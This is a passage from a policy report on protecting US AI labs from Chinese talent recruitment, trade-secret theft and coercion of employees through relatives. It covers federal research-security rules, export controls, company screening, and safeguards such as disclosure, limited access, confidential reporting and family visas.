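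These students were apparently avoiding America rather than choosing China. The data end before the pandemic, but the decline began two years before the China Initiative, so the study measures the effect of worsening relations in general. Flynn and colleagues think the main cause was perceived hostility. They point out that enrollment fell more in Republican-leaning states, and that the broader effects reached people of Chinese descent who had no professional ties to China.

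Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that the problem of a shrinking supply of students "may ultimately be larger than the departures". Recent visa measures could make it worse. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. But none of these studies extends to 2025, so they cannot show the effect of the new rules.

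### Jane Wu and Danhao Wang

Jane Wu was a neuroscientist at Northwestern University who worked on six active NIH grants in 2019, when the agency began investigating her research ties and funding in China. She always denied wrongdoing, and NIH declined to comment on the case, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). She was never charged. She died by suicide in July 2024, about seven months after NIH reportedly told Northwestern that its inquiry was over.

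Wu's estate has sued Northwestern University for discrimination, and says that NIH's investigation and the closure of her laboratory preceded her death (Tong 2025, *NIH probe and lab closure preceded Northwestern University professor's death, lawsuit says*). The suit concerns Northwestern's treatment of her as well as the NIH investigation. The order of events is a reason to examine both institutions' actions, but it does not establish why she died.

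Less is known about Danhao Wang, an electrical and computer engineering researcher at the University of Michigan who died on campus in March 2026. Michigan Advance reported that Chinese officials blamed "hostile questioning" by federal agents. CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead* said the station had confirmed that he spoke with federal investigators shortly before he died, and that university police were treating the death as a possible act of self-harm. US officials have not confirmed any questioning, and the FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fox News' *China cries foul after college researcher's fatal fall*. None of these reports establishes what agents asked him, whether they suspected him of anything, or whether an interview contributed to his death.

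### The defense of enforcement

Defenders of enforcement can accept many of these findings and still think enforcement was justified. CSIS, discussing the research by Jia and colleagues, wrote that limiting Chinese access to American technology and advanced research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects. Some of the lost collaborations may have been ones that enforcement was meant to end. Jia and colleagues cite Stoff and Tiffert, who found American institutions publishing with Chinese partners affiliated with the military. However, citations declined at most institutions and in many fields, including those with little connection to security.

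None of these studies estimates how many thefts the investigations prevented, which is difficult to judge because a theft that someone decided not to commit leaves no record. The evidence on disclosure is better, since institutions now report more cases to NIH themselves. But NIH attributes this to awareness of the rules, which it can improve without prosecuting anyone. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government actions had "unintended consequences" for Asian researchers, including a "difficult climate".

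The argument that people would have left anyway is persuasive for many established scientists, whose departures had been rising for more than a decade. It is much weaker for students who chose Canada or Britain over the United States, and it does not apply to scientists who stayed and lost funding.

### Whether fear discourages people from seeking help

None of these studies examined whether suspicion at work makes people less likely to tell an employer or the FBI about pressure on their relatives in China. The closest evidence comes from the AASF survey, in which 37 percent said one reason they felt unsafe was that the US or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators over something they said or did. The survey also found that 31 percent felt unsafe because others might report them to either government, though respondents could choose both reasons.

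The question does not distinguish between the Chinese and U.S. governments. When the University of Michigan survey asked only about Chinese retaliation against people close to the respondents, 10.7 percent chose it as a reason. The two surveys' samples differ too much to attribute the difference in results to fear of the U.S. government. Both surveys covered academics, and an AI company's employees may trust their security team more or less than professors trust a federal agency.

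Suspicion probably still discourages reporting. Someone who avoids a grant for fear of making a mistake on a form is unlikely to volunteer that a foreign security service has contacted them. NIH's experience does not contradict this, because the rise in reports came from institutions reporting their researchers, not from researchers asking for protection.

Flynn and colleagues cite only one study of company employees, in which Sim and Hong found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants put more effort into their jobs as tensions rose. If they did so because they felt less secure, a manager could easily mistake their fear for commitment.

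## Which safeguards exist, and which would reduce the risk?

The strictest American rules on talent programs apply to federally funded research. Frontier labs mostly fund their own research, so they depend on trade secret law, export controls and voluntary precautions.

### Rules for publicly funded research

The current rules began with *National Security Presidential Memorandum – 33* (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021. It tells agencies to require disclosures from scientists who lead federally funded projects or play a key part in them. These scientists must report their employers, their other research support, any titled positions (even unpaid ones), and any foreign government program they have joined or applied to. They must update this information every year, and an agency can ask to see the contract for a foreign program. Penalties range from removing a scientist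 from the project to barring them from federal funding.

NSPM-33 let most scientists join a talent program if they reported it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further, banning participants in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federally funded projects. Under the definition in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country that the secretary of state designates, an entity based in one of those countries, or an institution or program on certain Defense Department lists. The program must also offer something of value, such as money, a title or free travel, in exchange for at least one of nine things the law lists.

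Four of the nine resemble clauses in the contracts the Senate described in 2019: handing over nonpublic information without authorization, recruiting other researchers, hiding the arrangement from an employer or funder, and accepting a contract that is almost impossible to leave. The other five are duplicating the American project, taking a foreign post that breaks the grant's terms, having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks those terms, leaving the American institution or funder out of acknowledgments, and having to obtain funding from the sponsoring government for a foreign institution.

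Charles Lieber's contract would almost certainly meet this definition, because nine months' work a year in Wuhan conflicted with his full-time post at Harvard. The same contract from a German university would usually fall outside the definition. A talk at an open conference in Wuhan would normally fall outside it too, because the act protects open publication, conferences and advice to students unless a listed institution or program funds or runs the activity.

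Each key scientist must certify in the grant application, and every year afterward, that they are not in such a program. This would make a case like Franklin Tao's easier to prosecute. The appeals court overturned his conviction because the form he left blank went to his university when no funding decision was pending, whereas a false certification would go to the agency while it was deciding. The act also requires an agency, before it acts on a foreign contract, to show that an allegation is more likely true than not and, where practicable, to let the scientist respond and appeal. It bars agencies from targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

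Federal agencies were still putting research security rules into effect in 2026. The National Science Foundation began checking proposals and awards for undisclosed foreign ties in October 2025, according to North Dakota State University's guide *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. NASA was due to require security training after August 5, 2026, as four other agencies already did.

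Congress considered a much broader rule in 2025. The House version of the annual defense bill included the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers who collaborated with "hostile foreign entities". According to the University of Washington (2025), attending a conference could have counted as collaboration, and the act would have penalized researchers for contacts up to five years earlier. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, objected that American universities would have had to cut all ties with many foreign ones. Lawmakers left the act out of the final bill but kept a narrower limit on Defense Department money for anyone who receives support from a listed institution.

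### What applies to private labs

The ban in the CHIPS and Science Act covers people who contribute to a project with a federal research award. An engineer at OpenAI could therefore accept a part-time Qiming post without violating the ban, though doing so secretly would probably breach the engineer's employment contract. If a lab took a federal grant, the ban would cover only the people the agency designated on that project.

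Trade secret law covers everyone, but it is usually enforced only after the loss. Linwei Ding had uploaded about 14,000 pages before Google called the FBI. The law also does little about lawful departures. California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a lab there cannot stop a researcher from taking general skills to Tencent.

Export controls can prevent a transfer, but the US government used them bluntly in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards.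 The order was not a response to spying by employees.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the remaining limits four days later. The restriction's legal basis was doubtful, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology and had long held that using software remotely was not an export.

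Discrimination law limits what labs can do on their own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject or sideline people because of their national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a federal security clearance. Immigration law also bars most employers from preferring citizens to refugees or most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab may refuse to sponsor any work visas, but if it refused only for Chinese applicants, it would risk a national-origin claim. It can ask everyone with access to model weights the same questions about outside jobs and foreign approaches.

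### Company screening

In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and job candidates. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, a summary of the article, cites unnamed people who worked directly with the companies. The investment firm Sequoia Capital had encouraged some of the companies it backs to do the same. Saxena's summary for Asia Financial describes a screening system, sold by Strider, that uses data on Chinese talent plans and other methods of targeting companies to flag people for further checks.

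No company has published how many people such screening has flagged, or how many of them had done anything wrong. Screening at the hiring stage would probably have missed Ding, because Rongshu offered him a job about three years after Google hired him, and he applied to a talent program after that. Checks on people who already work at a lab are more promising if they look at conduct. Ties to a country don't show who is under pressure, and a very large number of people have them, though a security analyst quoted in the *Financial Times* may be right that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could make a person vulnerable.

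### What Washington offers and what it has cut

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, mostly covers military and intelligence use of AI. One paragraph directs the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Officials may share threat intelligence with the companies, test defenses with them and assist with "personnel vetting".

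Government vetting could find things a private company can't, such as a job candidate's past meetings with a known MSS officer. But the memorandum does not specify whom officials would vet, which records they would search or whether an employee could challenge the result. An agency might warn a lab about someone without being able to explain why, and the lab's easiest response would be to reject or dismiss the person. The memorandum's paragraph on the partnerships also does not list the FBI among the agencies that must form them, although the FBI investigates threats against people in the United States.

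The administration has reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had worked against technology theft since early 2023. On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) describes the new group's job as ensuring that "bad actors at home or abroad" do not manipulate AI. The group may take over some of the strike force's work, but preventing misuse of AI is a different task from prosecuting people who steal it.

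Former officials told the House intelligence committee in July that counterintelligence had not kept up. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that recent orders on quantum computing give the FBI and intelligence agencies specific duties to protect that research, but no equivalent framework exists for AI.

### Proposals compared

Most proposals address only one or two of the three problems. The table gives a judgment on each.

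| Proposal | Lawful recruitment | Theft | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by nationality | Makes Chinese recruiters' work easier | Removes some thieves and far more innocent people | Misses citizens with relatives in China |
| Security clearances | Little effect | Some deterrence and earlier warning | Mostly keeps exposed people out |
| Disclosure of outside roles | Reveals part-time offers | Can expose a rival business if someone checks | Little effect |
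| Access limited by need | Little effect | Protects files well, ideas less well | Limits what a threatened employee can hand over |
| Confidential reporting | Little effect | Can reveal an approach early | Helps directly |
| Travel advice | Little effect | Protects devices | Reduces the traveler's risk, not the family's |
| Visas for close relatives | May persuade staff to stay | Little direct effect | Removes much of the leverage if relatives can leave |

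None of these safeguards does much to stop a Chinese company from openly hiring a researcher from an American lab. Pay, interesting work and a secure right to stay in the United States probably matter more.

### Excluding people by nationality

The clearest proposals for exclusion concern the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories' sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to use AI in science. They wrote that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval for access in recent years.

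Cotton and Senator Mike Lee repeated the request in June, citing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). In August, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) described a bill that would exclude citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

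In their January letter, the senators claim that Beijing can compel Chinese scientists to reveal what they learned, which is plausible, especially if the scientists have family in China. They also claim that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over" to the Communist Party. The account of the letter includes no evidence that this is true of thousands of people, and some Chinese citizens abroad have refused officials' demands even though their families suffered considerably for it. The senators' stronger argument is that vetting so many visitors may overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, which is a reason to hire more staff or to admit fewer people to the most sensitive projects.

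Excluding people by nationality would have kept Ding, a Chinese citizen, out of a frontier lab. A ban on the five nationalities in the August bill would not have affected Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. A ban on all foreigners would still have missed Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who sold Twitter users' information to a Saudi official.

Nearly everyone such a rule excluded would be innocent, and some of them would go to Chinese competitors. That may be acceptable for a government laboratory doing classified weapons work, but a company that competes on the quality of its researchers would probably lose more knowledge by excluding these people than it would protect by preventing spying.

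### Security clearances

Government investigators examine a clearance applicant's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and relatives. Clearance holders must report many foreign contacts and trips, which could reveal a threat or a recruitment approach early. But Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both spied for Moscow for years while holding high-level clearances.

The larger problem for AI labs is that requiring security clearances would effectively exclude most foreign researchers, because non-citizens can rarely get more than limited access to classified information. Investigators also treat having close relatives under a hostile government as a possible reason to refuse a clearance, so a naturalized citizen could lose her job because Chinese police might visit her parents, even if they never have.

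Clearance investigations can take months, and a private company needs a government sponsor to get its staff cleared. Clearances make sense for a small team that handles classified work or receives intelligence about threats. Similarly, Feith proposed to the House intelligence committee that the government offer frontier labs vetting and investigative support, with stricter duties for companies that receive classified information or sensitive contracts.

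### Disclosure and limited access

Labs could require everyone with sensitive access to report any outside jobs, companies and investments, and any applications to foreign government programs, whatever the country. The list in the CHIPS and Science Act is a good starting point because it focuses on what a contract demands. The rule would cost little and give a lab grounds to act before it can prove theft.

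Disclosure does not work well without checks. Ding did not tell Google about either of his Chinese companies, and a form would not have made him disclose them. NIH caught many scientists because they listed Chinese employers on their published papers, but employees of frontier labs publish less. A lab would need to check some declarations against company registries and conference programs. It should check a random sample of staff as well as people it already suspects, or it will mostly find violations among the people it watches most closely.

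The main objection to reporting requirements comes from the failed prosecutions of professors over forms. A lab can reduce the risk of similar cases by explaining exactly what staff must report, letting them correct omissions without punishment, and dismissing people only for deliberate concealment. It could also copy the protections in the U.S. Code by telling accused employees what the allegation is and letting them appeal.

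Limiting access is the best protection against theft, because it works whatever the employee's motive or nationality. A company can let staff open only the files they need, require a second person to approve the most sensitive actions, and review unusual copying. Officials also have less to gain by threatening an engineer's parents if the engineer cannot access the model weights.

These limits would not have stopped Ding completely, because his job required some of the documents he took. Google's monitoring also missed most of his uploads. Research ideas are even harder to contain. A lab that stops teams from discussing failed experiments may repeat them, which wastes time and money every week, while a theft may never happen. Strict limits are easier to justify for weights and unreleased training methods than for ordinary research discussion.

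### Helping someone under pressure

If police visit an employee's parents, the employee needs someone to tell. A lab could name a small group outside the employee's chain of command to take such reports, and arrange a direct contact at the FBI. It would also have to promise that no one would lose their job, pay or visa sponsorship just for making a report. An employee who wants to move temporarily to less sensitive work should be able to do so without damaging their career.

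The evidence that a reporting system would work is indirect. An engineer at Google reported a stranger's approach at a New York gym. Defense contractors and universities that handle classified work already report suspicious contacts to a Pentagon agency. According to IANS, the agency received more than 22,000 reports in fiscal 2025 and identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information. Most reports evidently led to nothing, so a useful system has to tolerate false alarms. But these reports were mostly about outsiders' behavior, whereas researchers who report a threat to their family also reveal to their employer that they can be pressured.

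The strongest reason to separate reporting from discipline is the fear of investigation that many Chinese-born scientists described. It would probably keep employees from using a system that fed straight into an FBI inquiry about them. The company can't promise complete confidentiality, because it may have to act if secrets have already leaked, and it should explain this before anyone reports. Neither the company nor the FBI can protect a family in Chengdu, but they can document the threat, give advice on how to reply and make sure the employee does not face it alone.

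Travel advice is easy to give, and much of it is sensible. A researcher visiting China can leave work devices behind, tell someone the itinerary and know whom to call if officials stop them at the airport. Universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research support must already include travel security in their research security programs, according to UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas.

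Some AI companies' precautions are less well targeted. They have advised staff not to drink alone in hotel bars, and some discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, IANS reported. Excluding single men would penalize people for their sex and marital status, and might break discrimination law. A ban on visits to China would prevent a case like that of Youlin Chen, the seismologist detained in Beijing. But it would be hardest on employees with elderly parents there, and officials could still visit the parents. Paying for families to meet in Singapore or Tokyo would be kinder, if the relatives could travel.

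Visas that let close relatives settle in the United States would do the most to remove the leverage. Adult citizens can sponsor their parents without a numerical limit, but siblings they sponsor usually wait many years. Permanent residents cannot sponsor parents, and workers on the main skilled visa can bring only a spouse and unmarried children under 21. The employees most likely to be Chinese citizens therefore have the most difficulty bringing their parents over. Congress could create a small visa category for parents and siblings of researchers with access to the most sensitive technology.

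No government appears to have tested faster immigration for AI researchers' relatives as a safeguard, but the history of Soviet-bloc espionage supports the reasoning, since threats through relatives lost much of their force once those relatives could leave. The public cost would be small because few families would qualify. Officials would need to screen the relatives, and critics could fairly object that well-paid engineers would get their families in ahead of other immigrants who wait for decades.

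A visa doesn't help someone who can't leave China. An application could draw attention to the family, and Chinese officials could refuse to let them travel. Some parents would not want to leave their friends, doctors and language behind, and even if they left, officials could still pressure cousins or old classmates. A lab's offer of visa help should be voluntary and discreet, and the lab should never hold a family's decision to stay against the employee.
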